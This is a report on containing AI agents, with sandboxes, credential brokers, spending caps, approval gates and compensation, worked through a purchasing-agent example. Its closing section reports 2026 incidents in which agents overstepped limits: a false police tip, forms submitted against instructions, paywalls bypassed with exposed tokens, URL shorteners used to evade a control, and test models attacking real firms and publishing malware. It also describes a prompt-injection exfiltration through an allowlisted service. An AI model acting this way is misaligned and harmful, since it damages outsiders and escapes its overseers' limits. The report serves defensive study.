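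For many companies, the loss of usefulness will matter more than the delay. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, note that a virtual machine confines an agent's useful effects along with its destructive ones. If the spare-parts agent saves a corrected stock list inside a virtual machine, the maintenance manager won't see it until someone or something copies it out. The paper also predicts that users will quickly disable a sandbox that blocks all network access, because it disrupts their work.

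The ranking also has exceptions. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) rates containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the answer depends on which attack a company is worried about. Isolation also depends on installation. If bubblewrap is missing or doesn't work on a Linux computer, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning. A user who misses the warning may not realize that the command lacks the isolation described for the product.

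Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox. The respondents came from a professional network, a startup community and a university course, and Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal.

Prasakis also distinguishes between a sandbox's boundary with the host and its boundary with other machines. A separate kernel strengthens only the boundary with the host. If the manufacturer runs its agent in a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access, its own server is well protected, but the supplier's portal is as exposed as before.

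### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its three main agent products. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. No code runs on the user's computer, so the container protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers isolated from one another. The drawbacks are that the container's files last for only one session and the agent can't access the files on the user's computer.

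Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and needs access to their files and programs to be of much use. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic expected developers to be able to judge these requests. It later added a sandbox, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, in which the agent can write to the project folder without asking and has no network access by default.

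Claude Cowork does general office work, and its typical user can't read shell commands, the text instructions programmers use to control a computer. Anthropic therefore decided that an administrator should set a fixed boundary, and it runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the computer, one that the user picks and one for settings. Users can share their chosen folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. A misbehaving agent could still damage the files in that chosen folder.

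At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. This was the strictest version, since nothing outside the machine could grant the agent an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop outside the machine and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs.

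According to Anthropic, the standard components (gVisor, the hypervisor and the system-call filters) have been dependable in all three products, and most flaws have appeared in the software it built around them. A manufacturer that assembles its own sandbox should probably spend most of its testing time on its own proxy and settings.

### Approval prompts and automatic checks

Claude Code's original safeguard, permission prompts, led to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request the more of them they see. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of the prompts. That rate doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the commands were probably harmless and right to approve.

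Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study, and once in each session it replaced a normal permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may be more careful, because the testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer on a real project. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout.

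The sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent doesn't need approval for actions within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use, where most users presumably know the product well. This figure measures interruptions, not harm. Turning prompts off would also eliminate interruptions, so the reduction is an improvement only if the sandbox's limits are sound.

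Some actions still have to leave the sandbox, and for these Anthropic offers an automatic check called auto mode. A separate language model call reviews each potentially risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

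In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. The test set had only 52 such actions, all from employees' real sessions, so each one accounts for about two percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

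Auto mode did better on the dangerous commands from the testers' study, blocking 89% of them. Those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, while an overeager action often resembles what the user asked for. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, particularly because auto mode didn't check some file edits.

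Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode. All of Anthropic's figures support a product decision that the company was announcing or had already made.

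The manufacturer can still learn from them where to use approval. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People seem to examine proposals about their work more closely than proposals about technical steps. The purchasing clerk can't judge a shell command, but can easily see that 400 bearings is too many. So it makes sense to have the sandbox handle files and network addresses without asking anyone, and to save the clerk's attention for the order.

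### Keeping credentials outside

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that putting a password or key in an agent's environment exposes it to the agent's code, even if the company stores it in a secure vault. Code that can read a secret can also copy it. OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a separate component that adds the secret to approved requests after they leave the sandbox.

In *Tracekit Box*, for example, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder for the real credential. When a request goes to one of the exact hosts on the list, a proxy on the host computer replaces the placeholder with the credential. If either one appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the credential from any reply, in case the outside service sends it back.

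Suppose the spare-parts agent runs a script from a malicious web page, and the script tries to steal the login for the supplier's portal. With a broker, the script gets only a placeholder that doesn't work outside the sandbox. Without one, the thief could log in to the portal from another country months later, and the manufacturer's sandbox would have no control over what the thief did there.

An agent that logs in through a broker can't read the password, but it can still use the login to place an order, change the delivery address, or do anything else that the broker lets through and the account permits.

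Some brokers narrow this by checking the content of the request. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent sends its code changes through a proxy, which adds the real credential only after confirming that the changes are going to the right branch, or working copy of the project. The manufacturer could build a similar check that reads each order's total and withholds the portal login if it exceeds €2,000. This would enforce the limit in the registry entry, but someone would have to update the check whenever the supplier changed its order format.

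Few systems keep every secret outside the sandbox. OpenAI's arrangement leaves a key inside, where the agent's code can read it, but the key can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts. Cowork gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session, and the company can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login.

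### Isolation and visibility

Companies usually install security software on their computers that watches for suspicious programs and file changes. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. Claude ran inside a virtual machine that kept it from accessing the host's files. This isolation also prevented the host's security software from seeing the files and processes inside the virtual machine, although it could detect that the machine was running.

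Anthropic addresses this by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that the logs are not equivalent to live monitoring. If the spare-parts agent's script began deleting files in its shared folder at 2 a.m., the manufacturer might not find out until someone read the logs in the morning.

A company could choose weaker isolation to get its visibility back. With Seatbelt or bubblewrap, the agent's programs run as ordinary processes on the host, where security software can normally watch them. The company could also put a monitor inside the sandbox. OpenShell's supervisor runs there and sends its logs to a central service, but it reports only the events it was built to report and won't replace a general security product. Codex can also export records of commands, approvals and results, but the company has to turn this on.

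The network proxy is often the best place to monitor an agent, because all of the agent's permitted traffic has to pass through it. The proxy can record that the script contacted the supplier's portal at 10:42, whatever type of isolation the sandbox uses. It can record more detail if it decrypts the traffic.

### What runs outside the sandbox

A sandboxed agent usually has parts that run outside the sandbox. The model runs on its developer's servers or on a separate service, and the agent loop is often outside too, as in Cowork. Octopus Deploy quotes OpenAI's advice to keep approvals, tool routing and records in trusted infrastructure and to use the sandbox for files and commands. Keeping approvals outside the sandbox prevents code inside it from tampering with the approval process.

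Connectors are a bigger gap. In OpenAI's service, a remote connector runs on OpenAI's servers, not in the customer's sandbox. If the spare-parts agent sends its email through such a connector, the message never passes through the manufacturer's egress control, so removing the mail service from the sandbox's allowlist won't stop it. Adam and colleagues add that a tool's code may be proprietary and run on someone else's server, where the company can't inspect or confine it.

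Local connectors, which run on the user's computer, can also be outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit.

A product's sandbox may cover only some of its tools. Zed applies its sandbox to the tools that run commands and fetch web pages. The tool that edits files works outside it, as do connectors and agents from other companies. A file the agent writes can also run outside the sandbox later, when a developer starts the project in a normal terminal.

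Companies have to control these parts by other means. Codex can require approval for connector tools labelled as having side effects, and always requires it for those labelled destructive. As with gateway rules, this works only if the labels are accurate.

Before relying on a sandbox, the manufacturer should list the agent's tools and find out where each one runs. A typical purchasing agent may run its price script in the sandbox but send the email, the order and the payment through connectors outside it.

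### What a sound sandbox guarantees

Suppose the manufacturer avoids this problem by running all five steps of the purchase from code inside the sandbox, with a broker that holds the logins. Suppose also that the isolation has no flaws and the rules are correct.

In step 1, the code can read the stock database but can't open the payroll files on the same server. The database and the login determine which tables it can read. In step 2, it can visit the supplier's price page but not a site that the manufacturer hasn't listed, so it couldn't open a malicious link in the spreadsheet to an unlisted site. In step 3, it can send email only through the mail service on the allowlist. The sandbox doesn't check what the email says, so the message could mention that the packing line will stop on Friday.

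In steps 4 and 5, the sandbox guarantees that the code can't copy the portal password or the payment credential, and that it can't send an order to a supplier or payment provider that isn't on the list. Within the permitted portal, the code can order either 40 or 400 bearings unless there is a separate check on the quantity. The proxy's log can prove that the code contacted the portal and the payment provider, and when.

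A sandbox can also undo some of the agent's work, but only on the manufacturer's side. Sandlock can hold back all of a run's file changes and then keep or discard them, but it can't do this with network traffic. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing requests in the proxy until the manufacturer accepts the run, which would give the clerk time to look at the order. But the agent needs the supplier's reply to step 4 before it can pay the right amount in step 5, so the proxy would have to release the order before the run was complete. If the manufacturer then discards the run, the script and its files disappear, but the supplier still has an order for 40 bearings.

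## How can an agent harm an outsider while its registry and sandbox work as intended?

An unwanted order for 40 bearings is a nuisance that a phone call to the supplier can probably settle. An order for 400 would do more damage, and the agent could send it through the same portal with the same login. The registry entry would still be accurate and the sandbox would have no flaw. The general argument has five premises:

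1. A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach.
2. To do useful work outside the company, an agent needs at least one outside service that it can reach and the authority to use it.
3. The system that receives a request determines what the request does.
4. Some of the requests that the sandbox permits can therefore cause harm.
5. The deploying organisation often cannot reverse the result alone.

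If all five hold, an outsider can suffer harm that neither tool prevented and that the company can't repair without help.

No sandbox setting changes what the supplier's software does with an order once it arrives, but the rest of the argument depends on how the company uses the agent. An agent that only tidies the manufacturer's own stock records needs no outside service, so the argument doesn't apply to it. An agent that can only read public price pages has little authority to misuse. Whether the company can reverse an action depends on the action and on the other party's terms. For example, if the supplier's portal lets customers cancel until the goods ship, the manufacturer has a few hours to cancel an order without the supplier's help.

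The claim that some permitted requests can cause harm is the most open to dispute. It assumes that harmful and harmless requests can take the same permitted route and that nothing on the route distinguishes them. On the portal, the order for 400 differs from the order for 40 by one digit. A gateway that checks the registry would admit both, since the agent and the portal both have entries. A check on the quantity could separate them, but someone has to decide beforehand which quantity is wrong, and 400 may be right in a month when the manufacturer overhauls all its packing machines.

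A purchasing clerk could also type an extra zero, so the argument isn't specific to AI. But the clerk places a few orders a day and knows roughly how many bearings the machines use. An agent may not have that information, and it can repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks.

When a confirmation is lost, whether an agent's retry causes harm depends heavily on the receiving system. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but the connection fails before the agent hears back. When the agents simply tried again, they caused a duplicate effect in 53% of 960 trials. The usual remedy is to attach an identifying key to each request so that the receiving server can recognise and ignore a repeat. This reduced duplicates only to 45%, because only three of the twelve services kept a record of the keys. Those three had no duplicates.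 On five services with no protection of any kind, every trial produced a duplicate.

The main test used two small open models, so the rates for better agents may differ. But a better model wouldn't fix the lack of a record on the supplier's server. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that, with outside services in general, a sender can save its own copy of a request, but this doesn't create the missing record at the other end.

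### Data that left through an approved destination

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains its agents describes a case of harm through a permitted route, which an outside party reported to the company. Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its allowlist included Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. Claude followed hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder, and other files from the folder ended up in the attacker's account on Anthropic's service.

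The virtual machine, the limits on which folders the agent could read, and the network filter all worked as designed. The filter checked that the address was on the approved list, but not whose account the request used.

Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a destination allows every function the agent can reach there. When the manufacturer allows the supplier's portal, it may think it has allowed only orders, but it has also allowed the agent to change the delivery address, download trade prices and message the supplier's staff. If the portal can forward a quotation to any email address, the manufacturer has also given the agent a way to reach any inbox.

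After Anthropic's repair, the virtual machine can still reach Anthropic's service, but with tighter limits. A proxy inside the machine now inspects traffic to the service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so requests that use another account's key are rejected. The proxy also blocks a type of request that would make the service fetch material from elsewhere.

The proxy has to sit on the user's side because a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. Anthropic also runs the receiving service and issues the tokens, which gave it an advantage that most companies lack. The manufacturer would have to build its check around a portal that the supplier designed and can change. Even a perfect copy of the repair would only ensure that the agent used the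 manufacturer's own account, and the agent could still order 400 bearings from that account.

Two permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key too. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A rule that checks each call separately would flag neither action. Similarly, if the spare-parts agent's database login also lets it read production costs, it might include them in an email to the supplier to explain why a price is too high.

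### Instructions hidden in outside content

The malicious file in the Cowork case is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), this works because many applications put the developer's instructions and other people's data into a single text for the model, with no reliable way to mark where one ends and the other begins. The supplier's price page, an emailed reply and a delivery note can all contain sentences that the model treats as instructions.

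An agent may harm an outsider even when all its permissions are in order. Suppose a distributor's price page contains text that leads the manufacturer's spare-parts agent to cancel open orders with a rival distributor. The agent has a registry entry, runs in its sandbox and logs in to the rival's portal with a valid credential. The rival loses the sales, and its log records the cancellations as the customer's.

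An attacker doesn't need much access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, which the organisers designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The scenarios cover agents that use business tools, write software or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker controls only a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page.

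Models have become better at resisting such instructions. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses, the rate was 5% to 6%. Even if these self-reported figures are accurate, a purchasing agent that reads outside pages all day gives an attacker many attempts.

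A sound connector can still deliver a harmful document, so reviewing connectors isn't enough. Logs may not reveal the attack afterwards either. Anthropic warns that when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises designers to keep detecting hidden instructions but to assume that detection will sometimes fail. Limits on an agent's outgoing actions have to work whether the agent has made a mistake or is following a stranger's instructions.

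### The cost of an extra zero

Suppose the agent misreads a stock count and orders 400 bearings instead of 40, at €50 each. The order comes to €20,000, but the €2,000 limit in the registry entry doesn't stop it, and the portal accepts it.

The manufacturer could add a cap of €5,000 per order at its gateway, which leaves some room for urgent purchases. It could also add a cap of €6,000 per day. The two caps work differently on four patterns of ordering:

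| What the agent orders | Total value | With the cap per order | With the daily cap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bearings, once | €2,000 | Passes | Passes |
| 400 bearings, once | €20,000 | Stopped | Stopped |
| 40 bearings, ten times in one day | €20,000 | All ten pass | Three pass, seven stopped |
| 40 bearings, once a day for ten days | €20,000 | All ten pass | All ten pass |

Even without an attacker, an agent that retries after lost confirmations could place ten orders in a day. To stop repeated orders placed slowly, the manufacturer needs a cap over a longer period. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, checks each payment against daily, weekly and monthly limits. The totals include pending payments, so an agent can't exceed a limit by sending several requests at once. However, if several policies apply to an agent, the system approves a payment that any one of them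 permits, so an old emergency policy with a high limit would allow payments that stricter policies would block.

Caps also stop purchases that a company wants. *APEX* (2026) tested agents that pay for online services. Spending rules reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, which the paper attributes to the deliberate blocking of requests that exceeded the budget. If the packing line has stopped and the only suitable part costs €5,500, the manufacturer's cap will keep the line idle until someone makes an exception.

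Without a cap, the €20,000 order goes through. The payment provider lets the agent pay up to €10,000 at a time, so the agent pays in two instalments. The supplier takes the bearings back and refunds 85%, or €17,000, so the manufacturer loses €3,000. The €3,000 the supplier keeps may not cover the cost of packing and unpacking 400 bearings. The supplier may also have turned away another customer, whose machine then stood idle for a week and who gets nothing from the refund.

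Spending caps don't stop an agent from disclosing confidential information. Suppose the manufacturer's agent, trying to get a better offer, emails the supplier a confidential price from a competing supplier. This harms the competitor, which has no relationship with the agent. The manufacturer can apologise and ask the supplier to delete the email, but the supplier now knows the price.

### Less contact with the outside

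The manufacturer could remove the agent's network access, including any connectors that run outside the sandbox. The agent would then be unable to visit the price page, email the supplier, place the order or pay. An employee would have to do those four steps by hand, so the agent would lose most of its value. Removing access is a good choice for an agent that only forecasts demand, but a wrong forecast can still reach the supplier if the clerk copies "400" into the order form.

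A milder version lets the agent draft emails and orders while the clerk sends them. The agent still saves the clerk from having to find part numbers and compare prices. The main drawback may be delay, because if the agent discovers a shortage on Saturday, the order has to wait until Monday. The agent's visits to the price page would still show the supplier what the manufacturer is looking for. The draft also has to stay in the manufacturer's own systems, because if the agent fills a shopping basket on the portal, the supplier may see the quantity before anyone submits the order.

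Test copies of outside services let a company observe an agent's mistakes without harming anyone. Anthropic recommends that companies first run unfamiliar outside tools on fake data, in an environment that limits the damage. The manufacturer could ask the supplier for a test version of its portal, or build an imitation and keep it up to date, which would be expensive for one agent. Tests can show how often the agent orders the wrong quantity, but not how it will react to a price page that the supplier redesigns next month. The agent also has to use the real portal at some point.

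### Checking the content of a request

A gateway can check a transaction's amount, its recipient and the account the agent uses. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested such a check in a simulated bank. Uchibeke first ran a public contest, mostly in March 2026, in which people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a payment agent into breaking its rules. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight developers. In half of the set-ups, a fixed program compared every transfer with the agent's policy before the bank carried it out.

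Three of the policies permitted some recipients and forbade others. Under these policies, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it.

The models rarely made a forbidden transfer even without the check, and two of the 790 contest sessions used for these runs accounted for half of the cases. Uchibeke estimates that with the check the true rate is at most 0.38% per session. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, developed the check, though it has released the data and scoring code so that others can repeat the analysis. The result is still believable because the check has a simple task, comparing a recipient with a short list, and an attacker's persuasiveness doesn't affect that comparison.

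Every message in the experiment came from someone trying to defeat the agent, yet the bank carried out 25,370 payments with the check in place. These payments complied with the policy because they went to approved recipients, and Uchibeke doesn't try to judge whether anyone had a good reason for them. A check like this would stop the manufacturer's spare-parts agent from paying a stranger, but it would still let the agent pay an approved supplier for parts that nobody needs, as long as the amount was under the cap.

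Someone also has to write such a rule for each operation. This is practical for orders and payments, because the amount and the recipient are in fixed fields, but harder for emails. A gateway can check that an email goes to the approved supplier and search it for words such as "confidential", but it will probably miss a sentence that reveals a competitor's price without using those words.

### Approval for actions that can't be undone

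Another approach is to let the agent do reversible things alone and require human approval for the rest. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that companies classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and that a policy must explicitly authorise those in the last group. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a finer scale with five classes. Applied to the spare-parts agent, it might look like this:

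| Class | What it means | Suggested rule | Spare-parts example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Read the stock count |
| Restorable | Someone saved the earlier state, the agent's side can write it back, and no outsider saw the change | Act, then notify | Correct the manufacturer's own stock list |
| Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Place an order with a fixed cancellation fee |
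| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Place an order that the supplier may or may not take back |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect, as with disclosure | Never act alone | Email the supplier |

The scale counts intentionally sending content to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can later delete the message, so the clerk would have to approve every email about delivery dates. The scale is also strict about refunds. Waghmare and Sufi argue that a refund doesn't show that all the consequences have a limit. The idle machine at the supplier's other customer is an example. They add that a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

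People can disagree about which class an action belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance, and one of them then reviewed 150, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 matched the draft and 67 received a more serious class. This is weak evidence about which ratings are right, but it suggests that a company shouldn't copy a vendor's list without checking it. The same operation can also have different results in different systems. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, text typed into an ordinary form came back after they closed and restored a tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

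Approval takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to count how many approval requests various rules would have triggered. In 1,209 harmless runs, a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have triggered 1,895 requests, or about 1.6 per run. A company with thousands of runs a day would need several people to answer the requests, and they would be prone to approval fatigue.

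They also tested a rule aimed at data leaks. Once an agent has read data, it needs approval before sending anything to a destination that isn't on the allowlist. The rule required approval only nine more times in the harmless runs. It would have paused all 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The whole difference came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way for data to get out. The runs all used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what a person would have done when asked. The rule also exempts approved destinations, and the Cowork files left through one.

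An approver needs a request that is easy to judge. For actions with a large outside effect, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a structured proposal, a separate identity with narrow, expiring permissions to carry out the action, and a check of the result. The clerk would see "400 bearings, €20,000, usual quantity 40" and approve or refuse that specific order. The clerk could more easily miss a competitor's confidential price in a long email, particularly without knowing that it is confidential.

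### Delayed execution

A company can also delay actions, most simply with a timer. If the gateway holds every order for an hour, the maintenance manager has an hour to notice the 400 bearings. But this helps only if someone checks the orders, and it also delays urgent parts.

A more elaborate version holds an action until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed. It carries out reversible actions immediately and reverses them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the task is complete, and doesn't carry them out if the task fails first.

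The test used a workflow that mixed reversible steps with a message to a real mail and web receiver. In each trial, one of five problems should have stopped the message, such as a failed tool, a timeout or a decision based on outdated information. With 100 trials for each problem, every method was tested on 500 messages that should not be sent.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
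| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding the message until the task is complete | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that it should have sent, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also reached zero after the researchers set them up specifically for email, which took more code. The test covers only failures the researchers chose, in a prototype they built, so it doesn't predict how Atomix would perform in a real company. The 300 errors after a misclassification may be the most useful result, because they show how much Atomix relies on someone labelling each tool correctly.

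Mohammadi and colleagues state that their system doesn't judge whether an action makes sense. An order for 400 bearings that causes no error would go through. A company can add its own check just before the release, but it still has to decide what the check should look for. The system also can't guarantee that two held actions succeed together. If it releases the payment and the confirmation email then fails, the company has to deal with the failure itself.

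For the spare-parts agent, the order would probably count as reversible at a cost, so it would reach the supplier at once. The payment and the emails would wait. Instead of a reply to an email, the agent would get a notice that its message is in a queue, so it couldn't ask about delivery dates and use the answer in the same task. The manufacturer would have to make that email a separate task, and the gate would then release it with very little delay.

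### Compensating actions

Compensation is a much older idea than AI agents. Long database transactions hold data that shorter ones need, so *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed. Other users can see the result of each small transaction as soon as it finishes, even if the saga later fails.

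A company can write both an action and the step that compensates for it in its own database, but on the portal that second step is up to the supplier. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, notes that outside commitments often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an action.

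Recent systems automate compensation where it exists. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If a call fails, the system may retry it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the reversing tools, undoing later steps before the earlier ones they depend on. In the paper's tests, the system was at least 1.5 times better in both speed and amount of model use than methods that ask a language model to plan the recovery.

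If the system finds no reversing tool, it assumes that the original action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. For actions with outside effects, a missing reversing tool often means that the effect can't be undone. The email with the competitor's price has no reversing tool for this reason, and the system would treat it as harmless. The manufacturer should review every tool that has no reversing tool listed before it relies on such a system.

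Undoing an agent's change can also cause harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after an agent's edit, they erased everything that someone else had added in the meantime. A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the decision to a person. Suppose the agent has overwritten the delivery address in the supplier's customer record, and the supplier restores the record from last week's backup. This corrects the address but erases a new phone number that another department has given the supplier since the backup. The manufacturer can't check for this itself because it can't see the supplier's history of changes.

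Compensation works best when both sides agree on it before anything goes wrong. The manufacturer could ask for free cancellation within two hours and a fixed cancellation fee after that until the goods ship. Cancelling an order before it ships would then have a known maximum cost, and the clerk could let the agent place small orders on its own. The supplier may charge for these terms or refuse them, especially if the manufacturer is a small customer. The agreement wouldn't cover the competitor whose price the agent revealed, or the customer the supplier turned away.

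## What did agents do in outside systems in 2026, and which controls failed?

In 2026, agents sent unwanted forms, took data without paying for it and broke into other organisations' computers. These cases are real, unlike the example of the spare-parts agent's extra zero. Most of the published cases involve agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing. The mildest cases most closely resemble a purchasing agent's daily work.

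### Forms, fees and a false tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its best-known case dates from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was instructed in a test to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the agent filled in and submitted. The page didn't describe a suspect, but according to Search Engine Journal, the agent wrote in the tip that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page.

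The agent's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, according to Search Engine Journal, and creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. They didn't mention ordinary forms. A sandbox couldn't have helped, because the task required live websites, and anyone who can open the page can send a tip. The manufacturer could easily make the same omission. If it told the spare-parts agent only not to open accounts or make extra payments, the agent could still request a service visit through a supplier's form, and a technician might drive to the factory for nothing.

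The tip did little damage because a filter on the receiving side caught it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic thinks the agent was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. That may be right, but a detective reading the tip could not have known that.

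In another test, the same model had an instruction that did cover forms, telling it to stop before the final submission. The rule was right, but the model submitted a form on a government website several times, apparently because it misjudged how the site worked and expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report citing Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not consider them.

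Other agents got around restrictions on data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public records that normally cost money, once from a local government's property map and once from a state agency's dashboard. Both sites gave every visitor's browser a working access token, which the agent used to query the database directly. The dashboard case happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, not during a test. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculation there.

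Several models also used free URL shorteners to get around one of Anthropic's own controls, a limit on URL length in some of its tools for fetching web pages. The limit is partly meant to block injection attacks.

Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. A purchasing agent will often get such tasks, for example when a supplier discontinues a part or closes its portal for maintenance. A persistent agent that found a dealer's login in an old email might well use it to get the price.

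Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Nothing published so far contradicts this, but it is hard to check because the company withheld the names of most affected organisations, in some cases at their request. The Philadelphia police, who have given their own account, took the matter more seriously than Anthropic did.

### Tests with an open connection to the internet

Anthropic's earlier disclosures were more serious. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models attacked three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the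 tests. The models also ran without the classifiers that filter out prohibited cyber activity in released products, since the tests measure what a model can do without them.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose website had the same name. The model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records.

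Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. The model had not chosen this company as a target, and anyone who installed the package could have been a victim.

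An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was real.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then attacked an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings. A working way to quit might have prevented the attack, so the manufacturer should give its agent a simple way to stop and report that it can't complete an order.

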